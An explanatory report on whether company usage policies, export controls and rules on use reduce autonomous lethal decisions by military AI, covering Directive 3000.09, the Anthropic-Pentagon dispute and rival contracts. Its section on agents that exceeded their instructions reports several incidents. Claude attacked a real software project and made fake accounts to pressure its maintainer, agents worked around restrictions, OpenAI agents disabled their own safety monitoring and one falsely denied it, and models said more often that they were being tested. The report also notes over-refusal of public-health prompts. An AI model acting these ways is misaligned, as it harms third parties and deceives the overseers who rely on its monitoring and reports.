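# Whether restricting military access to AI reduces the risk of autonomous lethal decisions

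## What counts as an autonomous lethal decision, and how access to AI is restricted

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and destroy radars. Cheap drones and better image recognition have since widened the range of targets that machines can find and hit without help. In 2013 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons, and the talks began in 2014. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Companies, exporting governments and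 lawmakers have all tried to restrict what armed forces may do with AI. Whether their restrictions make autonomous attacks rarer or less harmful depends first on what counts as a machine's decision to kill.

### Who selects the target

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Much of the debate borrows the American definition, from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). That definition depends on whether the weapon or an operator chooses the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

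The definition therefore depends on the word "select", which is ambiguous. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the researcher Heather Roff asking whether it means "detect" or "select". The 2012 version of the Directive, quoted in Gubrud (2015), defined selection as the "determination" to engage a target, and the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. The newer wording sounds less like judgment and more like recognition, which software can do. It is unclear whether the drafters meant anything by the change.

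Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe autonomy by the human's place in a loop. With a human "in the loop", a person chooses each target or group of targets before the weapon engages, which corresponds roughly to a semi-autonomous weapon. With a human "on the loop", the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon counts these weapons as autonomous because they will go ahead if the supervisor does nothing. Human Rights Watch (2013) treats them as fully autonomous only when supervision is so limited that it hardly matters. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation.

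*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with context and do not require a person to approve each attack. Conn also reports Roff's further complaint that "human in the loop" distracts from what the human decided. Roff argues that people will always decide to send a weapon out, so in some loose sense a human is always in the loop.

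Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, describes the older division of labour, in which hardware did the destroying and people decided when and how to use it. Those decisions are easier to see in the targeting cycle, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, which US forces commonly split into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a drone unit hunting artillery, someone notices a shape under a treeline in a video feed (find), works out where it is and that it is a gun and not a tractor (fix), and keeps it in view (track). A commander decides whether to hit it, with what, and at what risk to anyone nearby (target). A pilot flies the drone in (engage), and a second look from above shows whether the gun still works (assess). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts the crew for one such strike in Ukraine at three to six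 people.

Software can take over any step in the targeting cycle. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and home in. But a person must choose which target, or which specific group, to engage. An autonomous lethal decision occurs when a machine's output determines that a particular person or vehicle will be attacked and no human has selected that target.

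### Three weapons on the scale

A warship's missile-defence gun is autonomous by this definition. Once the crew switches it on, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires within seconds unless a sailor stops it, so the human is "on the loop". The Pentagon requires senior review for most autonomous weapons but exempts such guns if an operator supervises them, they fire at equipment rather than people, and they defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for manual defence. Gubrud, who wants to ban weapons that search for their own targets, would also allow automated defences against incoming munitions, with supervision and limits on range.

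A drone that homes on a target its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that operators largely piloted by hand, letting it steer itself only for the final dive. It could keep pursuing the selected target even if the radio link failed. This ability matters because jamming the link is the standard defence against drones, and jamming doesn't stop a drone that can finish the attack alone.

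The third case is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds something to hit. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars in this way since the early 1990s. Its operators choose the type of target and the search area, and the munition finds the particular radar, so the human is out of the loop. Russia's V2U, which appeared in Ukraine in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to do the same with a wider range of targets, but it is uncertain how far it does so. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

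The same machine can also move along the scale without any change to its hardware. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission unaided. Anduril markets them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement, which would put the operator in the loop. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2, maintains that a person directs the drone's strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that it had attacked retreating forces in Libya on its own. Outsiders who examine a drone's wreckage can learn its capabilities, but not necessarily how much its owners let it do without human approval.

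### The scattered tank formation

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definitions do not settle whether the drones may now search for the tanks one at a time or, if they do, who selected each tank.

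There is little doubt that the swarm is semi-autonomous at launch. The Department of Defense lists a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group", so a commander who chose the formation chose every tank in it. The classification is harder once the formation has broken up and a drone finds a single tank behind a barn. If a reconnaissance aircraft kept each tank in view and passed its position to the swarm, this tank is demonstrably one the commander chose. If nobody kept track, the software can establish from the tank's appearance and rough location only that it is the right type of tank in the right area. Under the Pentagon's glossary, a model of tank is not a specific target group, so in that case the software selected the tank, not the commander.

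Homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous because crews fire them so that, in all probability, only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Delay quickly makes this harder to ensure. A tank moving across country at 30 kilometres an hour covers half a kilometre in one minute and ten kilometres in twenty, so the area it might be in grows from less than one square kilometre to more than 300. An area that large may well contain other tanks, including some from a unit the commander never considered, or one whose crew is trying to surrender.

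The Directive requires a weapon to break off or ask the operator if it cannot complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. This helps if the limits are tight. A commander who gives the swarm an hour and a whole valley has in effect authorised it to search for targets, and the drones can stay within their limits while attacking tanks that no person has seen.

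Gubrud had raised much the same difficulty over the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. After launch, it can search for an enemy fleet and identify the ship it will attack while out of contact with any human. Its computers score how well a ship matches the stored description, and the threshold must be below certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. He concluded that a weapon working without further human intervention is autonomous, regardless of what a person selected beforehand. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 Directive, and Michael Horowitz preferred to look at the decision the human makes. They objected that Gubrud's test would count a Second World War torpedo that homed on propeller noise as autonomous, which would make the debate unwarranted.

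Their test works well for the torpedo, because the crew has a particular ship in mind and fires at it. It works poorly for the scattered tanks, because the human chose a group that the weapon can no longer find as a group. Without continuous tracking, it is more accurate to say that nobody selected the tank behind the barn. Just Security is more cautious, saying that such a search would "arguably" break the chain of human judgment and that it is unclear whether the commander would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

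### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which gathers data onto a digital map. Every regional US command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). According to figures from the journalist Katrina Manson, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

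Software of this kind falls outside Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems. Formally, an officer who approves a recommended target has selected it, however briefly they reviewed it. But errors at this stage can kill as many people as a faulty seeker. Aftergood (2016), describing a manual for human planners in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, noted that mistakes in choosing and validating targets can cause "horrific civilian casualties". The use of AI in targeting is likely to grow. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more AI in designating targets.

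A House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that plans operations, develops targets or recommends engagements, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. CSIS proposes redefining "autonomous weapon" to include software that commands drones and can select and engage targets without an operator. That definition would still exclude Maven as the military describes it, because a person approves the strike.

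### Three kinds of restriction

A supplier restriction is a limit that a company sets on what a military may do with its AI. The company can write the limit into a usage policy or contract, or enforce it technically, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. The limit binds only that company's product, so the military may substitute another by buying from a competitor, building its own system, or downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's consent. The Pentagon has sought contracts that instead permit "any lawful use". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or, without government approval, materially alter an AI system on which US forces depend. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate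 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to end contracts with companies that wish to limit government use. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct against its policies and allows waivers of up to a year.

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. Some controls cover the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Others cover drones, their components or complete weapons, and the Pentagon reviews foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under its existing technology-security and disclosure processes. These controls are meant to limit what foreign buyers can build, and they do not restrict the exporting country's own forces. They also affect decisions to kill only indirectly, because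 the same chip can be used to sort parcels or recognise tanks, and the official who grants the licence has to guess how it will be used.

Rules on use bind the armed force itself, through a treaty, a statute or an internal order. Their wording varies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition either. Directive 3000.09 is a rule on use, and it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

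A draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee would put the American standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records the data and logic behind its target selection. In the example of the scattered tanks, these records would be the most direct way to find out afterwards which tanks a person had chosen. The draft also covers AI that plans attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not spell out what human judgment would look like.

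### Two meanings of "reduces the risk"

A restriction can reduce the risk of autonomous lethal decisions in two senses. It can lead to fewer attacks that no person decided on, and it can lead to fewer wrongful deaths, where a force attacked the wrong target or harmed civilians more than international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) permits. Even if every attack that no person decided on hit a lawful target, the number of such attacks would matter to someone who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill, but not to someone who cares only about the victims.

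If a state bans all autonomous weapons and its officers approve strikes from a list drawn up by software, a person decides every attack. But an officer with only a few seconds to check each target may still approve a strike on a former barracks that became a clinic last year, killing the patients. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies may gradually come to accept limited human judgment and that protection for civilians may slip. The Pentagon might not count such a strike as a failure under Directive 3000.09, which aims to reduce "unintended engagements", because the officer did, in a sense, intend to hit the misidentified building.

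In a 2018 white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automating target identification and engagement can make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, banning it would reduce the number of attacks that no person decided on but increase civilian deaths.

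## The case for suppliers refusing some military uses

Anthropic, the best-known company to refuse, objects to putting today's AI models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Pentagon), its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is "simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets with no human in the loop. He argued that a company that knowingly supplied it for that purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet. The company does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thought that even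 fully autonomous ones might prove critical.

According to Amodei, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and the Pentagon did not accept. The company's stated reason for refusing would no longer apply if the models improved and someone built the guardrails. Its position therefore differs from that of campaigners who think a machine should never choose whom to kill. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives reliability as the only reason for the weapons refusal, but cites fundamental rights as the reason for refusing mass surveillance of Americans.

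The refusal may also be narrower than it sounds. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". A drone swarm that an operator supervises and can override counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, but might not under Amodei's definition.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The Pentagon did not dispute in court that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals. Judge Rita Lin listed this among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the risk grows when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little or no supervision.

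Several such failures came to light in 2026. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

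Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that two OpenAI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so.

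The resemblance to targeting is partial. An agent that treats a limit as an obstacle would be unlikely to follow Directive 3000.09's requirement to break off or consult the operator. If sent after the scattered tanks, it might follow them out of the search area and into a village. The British replay is more worrying, because a list of protected sites helps only if it changes what the system does.

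However, none of these agents was choosing what to shoot at. They had many software tools and a lot of freedom in using them, whereas the image-recognition software in a drone cannot open fake accounts or reinterpret its orders. It makes simpler errors, such as mistaking a tractor for a gun. The incidents are therefore good evidence against letting a general-purpose agent control weapons, but they provide very little evidence about narrow recognition software, and none about whether either would pick wrong targets more often than people do. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's tests, but their output also included more statements that they were being tested, which makes their behavior outside a test harder to predict.

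Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets safeguards for customers who use Claude to control equipment capable of high-risk physical actions. The current version, dated 12 November 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. A controller that does not depend on the model's output must enforce limits such as speed or operating area. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. A weapon could meet the first two conditions, at least while its link works, but the third would remove the resistance to jamming that makes autonomy attractive to armies.

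### What a refusal might achieve

Supporters of supplier restrictions also argue that developers know best how their models fail. In a January 2026 email to the Pentagon, quoted by Judge Lin, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. This is plausible for a model that Anthropic trained and has tested for months. But before each deployment, the Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations, using prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises them. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts once the model is in use. It may therefore know rather little about how Claude behaves in a command post, despite knowing a great deal about the model in general. This gap supports the joint research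 Amodei offered as much as it supports leaving the decision to the company.

A refusal can also allow time to test systems and pass laws. A company can decline a contract in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a statute. According to the legal website Lawfare, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Three months later, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warned that, without new laws, Pentagon contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds. The delay helps only if someone uses it to test the systems or write the rules, and if the Pentagon cannot buy the same capability elsewhere in the meantime.

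The third argument is that a public refusal sets an example. It shows other companies, their staff and foreign governments that a serious supplier thinks a use is wrong or premature, and it may make quiet agreement more embarrassing. There is some sign of this. A day after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three "red lines", including one on autonomous weapons, and described them as generally shared by several other frontier labs. Google's later contract also mentions autonomous weapons. It is hard to know whether either company would have done this anyway, and the example did not persuade them to turn down the Pentagon's main demand. On 1 May, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, among the companies that had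 signed. The news site Claw Times, relaying a report in The Guardian, said all seven had agreed to "any lawful use".

### How a restriction works

The simplest supplier restriction is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts along with the product. Anthropic monitors what its commercial customers do, so it can warn those who break its policy, slow their access or cut them off. It cannot monitor use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Judge Lin called the limit on military use "purely contractual" and found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on those networks ends with providing the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor in Claude Gov, the government version, records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic has no access to the scores.

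Anthropic's lack of access to Claude after deployment makes it hard for the company to enforce its usage policy. If an officer used Claude in a way the policy forbids, Anthropic might first learn of it from a newspaper. Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran. The same lack of access helped the company in court, where the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's reply that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the model is deployed.

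A contract clause adds a legal remedy, but the strength of that remedy depends on the type of contract. Some of the Pentagon's AI work runs under "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside much of ordinary procurement law. Lawfare points out that the parties to these agreements negotiate their own guardrails and way of settling disputes, within federal law. Without knowing the type of agreement, an outsider cannot tell whether a red line is enforceable.

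Refusals trained into the model are different because they apply wherever the model is used and need no monitoring. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT declined a request to prioritise targets for drone strikes. But trained refusals are imprecise, because a request to pick out the tanks in a photograph looks much the same whether it comes from a museum, an intelligence analyst or a targeting cell. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

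Refusals trained into a model also alarm the Pentagon more than a contract clause does. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Lin, who ruled on the other designation a month earlier, saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

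The Pentagon has looked for models that refuse less. The Intercept obtained a contract document describing OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says no active OpenAI contract contains the phrase.

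OpenAI relies more on controlling where its model runs. Its agreement allows only cloud deployment, so OpenAI does not install the model on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI also screens the model's inputs and outputs with its own classifiers, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. It argues that these measures let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, and that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism fits what Judge Lin found about Anthropic.

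OpenAI goes further and says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, so its cloud-only rule makes such use impossible. This is convincing for a munition that has lost its radio link, but less so for a swarm that still has one, because software on a distant server could assign a target to each drone before the enemy jams the link. In that case, OpenAI depends on its classifiers and staff to detect the use, and on the wording of its contract.

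### The wording of the limits

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon has always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", according to evidence that Judge Lin accepted. The phrase has no exception for legal uses. It could cover only weapons that nobody is watching, as Amodei's definition suggests, or every weapon that selects its own targets.

OpenAI's published red line, which rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", is just as plain, but the clause in its contract is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may forbid nothing once an autonomous weapon has passed the Pentagon's own review. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies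 as they exist today, so a later loosening would not apply. In the passage it published, however, the only dated weapons policy is the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which appears in a sentence about testing. Even if the contract does lock in today's policy, it would be locking in a permissive standard.

Google's contract is classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes, and outsiders know its terms only through a report in The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main clause, in which the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". These are the only Pentagon terms compared here that mention target selection, so on paper they partly cover decision support.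 They are also the easiest to get around, because "should not" expresses an expectation, nobody has defined "appropriate", and Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, Google must also help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

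xAI is the simplest case. SpaceX accepted any lawful use, and the reported terms name no separate limit on weapons, which leaves the law and the Pentagon's own policy. Such sweeping permission is not the norm in the arms trade. thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a comparison of the Anthropic and OpenAI deals, describes explicit "all lawful use" language as atypical of defence contracts and notes that Anthropic's original agreement had none.

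Companies can also change their minds. In 2018, after staff protests led it to withdraw from the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Fourteen months later it signed the classified deal, one day after more than 580 employees had urged its chief executive to refuse, The Next Web reported. Google was still willing to turn down some military work after dropping the pledge. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware.

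Anthropic has also loosened its limits, though by less. A 2025 Anthropic help page gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might allow selected government customers to do, but kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon's platforms also permitted offensive cyber operations. In the negotiations, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop two.

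### Refusing to help choose targets

Some technology workers and researchers think a ban on full autonomy is too narrow, because it leaves decision-support systems alone and most of what can go wrong does so before an officer sees the list of targets. The Google employees asked their company to refuse classified work of this kind altogether. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, read the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025, which cover prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her describing engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. All four contracts provide for information to flow in both directions, so the companies are doing more than supplying a finished product.

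Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, shares the worry about targeting recommendations but does not think corporate guardrails are the answer. She told The Intercept that companies are gaining power over matters in war, including guardrails, "that are ultimately state obligations".

The case for refusing decision support rests on Anthropic's own premise that models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. If so, their recommendations will also contain errors, which a person has to catch. Suppose that one in a hundred recommendations is wrong. At the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process, officers would see 50 wrong targets a day, and if they caught four out of five, they would still approve ten. These rates are invented, but they show how a small flaw in a system that recommends targets can kill more people than a large flaw in a weapon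 that an army rarely uses.

Anthropic applies something close to this wider refusal to customers other than the Pentagon. Its public policy forbids customers to develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and lists battlefield management among the prohibited kinds of tracking. A separate provision lets the company relax its rules for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The company evidently regards targeting software as dangerous for most customers to use, and has decided that the Pentagon is an exception.

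One objection is that a company selling AI for intelligence and planning has already joined the targeting cycle. The uses that Amodei proudly listed in February include intelligence analysis and operational planning. In the six-step version of the cycle, intelligence analysis helps find and fix a target, and planning helps a commander decide whether and how to hit it. Anthropic's refusal applies only when the machine also makes that choice and carries out the attack. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published in March, Amodei (2026) promised to keep supplying these tools during "major combat operations", at nominal cost, for as long as the transition to another supplier required and the government allowed.

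Anthropic can answer that it never claimed to stay out of war, and that it is consistent to sell a planning tool while refusing to power an autonomous weapon, because a person can stop the planning tool's mistake before it harms anyone. Amodei wrote that the company's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. The Pentagon disputes that Anthropic fully kept to this. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. That would have involved the company in operations, but Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction beyond its usage policies.

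The reply depends on the quality of that person's review, and Anthropic requires less of the Pentagon on this point than of its civilian customers. A bank that uses Claude to recommend whether to grant a loan must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with authority to change it. Neither of the two exceptions that Anthropic fought for requires this of an officer who approves a target. A supplier could add such a condition without withdrawing from intelligence work, for example by requiring a minimum review and a record of what the officer checked. On a classified network, the supplier would still struggle to find out whether anyone complied.

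## The case for leaving the limits to governments

Officers who use AI on a classified network already answer to people other than the supplier. Military lawyers advise them, inspectors audit them, courts-martial can try them, and Congress can cut off their funding. The Pentagon and those who agree with it think limits on military AI should come from these institutions, and that a company selling a model to the armed forces should accept every use the law allows.

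### Who answers for the use of force

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. An officer who orders an unlawful strike can go to prison, and a president who handles a war badly can lose the next election. The head of an AI company may have good judgment but does not answer to voters.

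This argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are wise. If a supplier may forbid autonomous weapons because it considers them unreliable, another could forbid the use of its model to defend Taiwan because it has customers in China. In both cases, a company would be making a decision about public policy, and soldiers would bear the consequences.

Some people who distrust the Trump administration accept the principle. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Nguyen and Horowitz, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that handles requests for review under Directive 3000.09, writes that experts from both parties have long argued for keeping humans in the chain of command responsible for military AI, but he doubts that this White House will do it.

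Existing law also binds commanders, whatever software they use. International humanitarian law requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions, and the Directive repeats the obligation for anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon. A supplier's clause adds little to this law except a second, weaker means of enforcement, unless it forbids strikes that the law allows, in which case it replaces a public rule with a private one.

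### Dependence on a supplier

Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, starts from the security agencies' dependence on AI infrastructure they do not own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" reportedly grew out of this dependence. Press reports indicated that US forces had used the model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials began to fear that the company might try to limit uses it disapproved of.

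Suppose a headquarters is using a model to help plan an evacuation under fire. If the supplier suspends the account, the staff must go back to slower methods partway through. An unannounced update could be worse, because the staff might not notice that the new version ranks possible missile sites differently from the one they trained with. To prevent such disruptions, NSPM-11 bars any "commercial entity or adversary" from having the power to disable or alter these systems. It makes sense to name both, since a foreign intelligence service could try to take over any channel through which a supplier can alter a deployed model.

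The memorandum keeps the ability to switch a system off but gives it to the government. Agencies must be able to monitor a system and correct it when it goes wrong. But a supplier who discovers a dangerous flaw needs official approval before making a material change, which could delay the repair.

The danger was smaller in the dispute that prompted this debate than supporters of the argument suggest, because Anthropic could not alter Claude or shut it down on classified networks. But a supplier can decline to provide the next version, and models improve so quickly that a military left with last year's would soon be well behind.

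The worry about "supplier boundary control" goes beyond sudden withdrawal, because a company that sets the permitted uses of its model also limits some of what a force that depends on the model can do. The proposed remedy is to make models replaceable. The military keeps control of the data and the software its operators see, and connects models to them through a standard interface. Staff can then run the same tests on several models and switch if one supplier refuses a task. NSPM-11 moves in this direction by ordering agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors, adapt open-source technology, or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable. Nguyen describes the aim as preventing any single company from becoming a choke point.

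The Pentagon can replace an AI model much more easily in an office than in a weapon. An officer can switch overnight to a different model for summarising reports. But the Directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if new algorithms take it outside the scope of its approval, and passing tests with one model doesn't show that a swarm would pass with another. Applying its own testing rules more strictly therefore makes it harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers in the weapons that Anthropic refuses to power.

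### Restraint and rivals

NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using autonomous military technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service notes that senior Pentagon officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If both sides jam radio links, an army that insists on remote control will lose its drones while the enemy's autonomous ones keep striking. The first army's restraint then protects only the enemy's soldiers from autonomous attack.

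Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it objects to using today's models in autonomous weapons and not to such weapons in principle. The Pentagon is also planning for many more autonomous machines. Trevithick (2026), in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*, reports that a new command for autonomous and robotic capabilities is due to start work in late 2027.

The argument that a supplier's refusal helps rivals is hard to reconcile with the argument that AI models are replaceable. If the Pentagon can easily replace a supplier that refuses, the refusal gives rivals hardly any advantage. If it cannot, driving the supplier away itself harms the military. Horowitz asks how the United States will benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

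### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon's best evidence that it can limit itself is Directive 3000.09. CSIS, writing before the 2023 revision, called its senior review "incredibly rigorous".

An office that wants to build a weapon must first check whether the Directive applies. The Directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. If it does apply, the office must check whether the Pentagon intends the weapon to select and engage targets by itself in any mode. If so, the weapon needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The text of the Directive exempts weapons with only semi-autonomous modes, although the Congressional Research Service describes the review as covering some of them.

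Besides the missile-defence guns on crewed ships and bases, two other groups of autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. The first group defends deployed drones or uncrewed boats by attacking materiel (military equipment) under an operator's supervision. For this group, the text does not require the incoming attack to be too fast or too large for manual defence. The second group uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming. Pentagon guidance must require officials to document any exemption before development and again before fielding.

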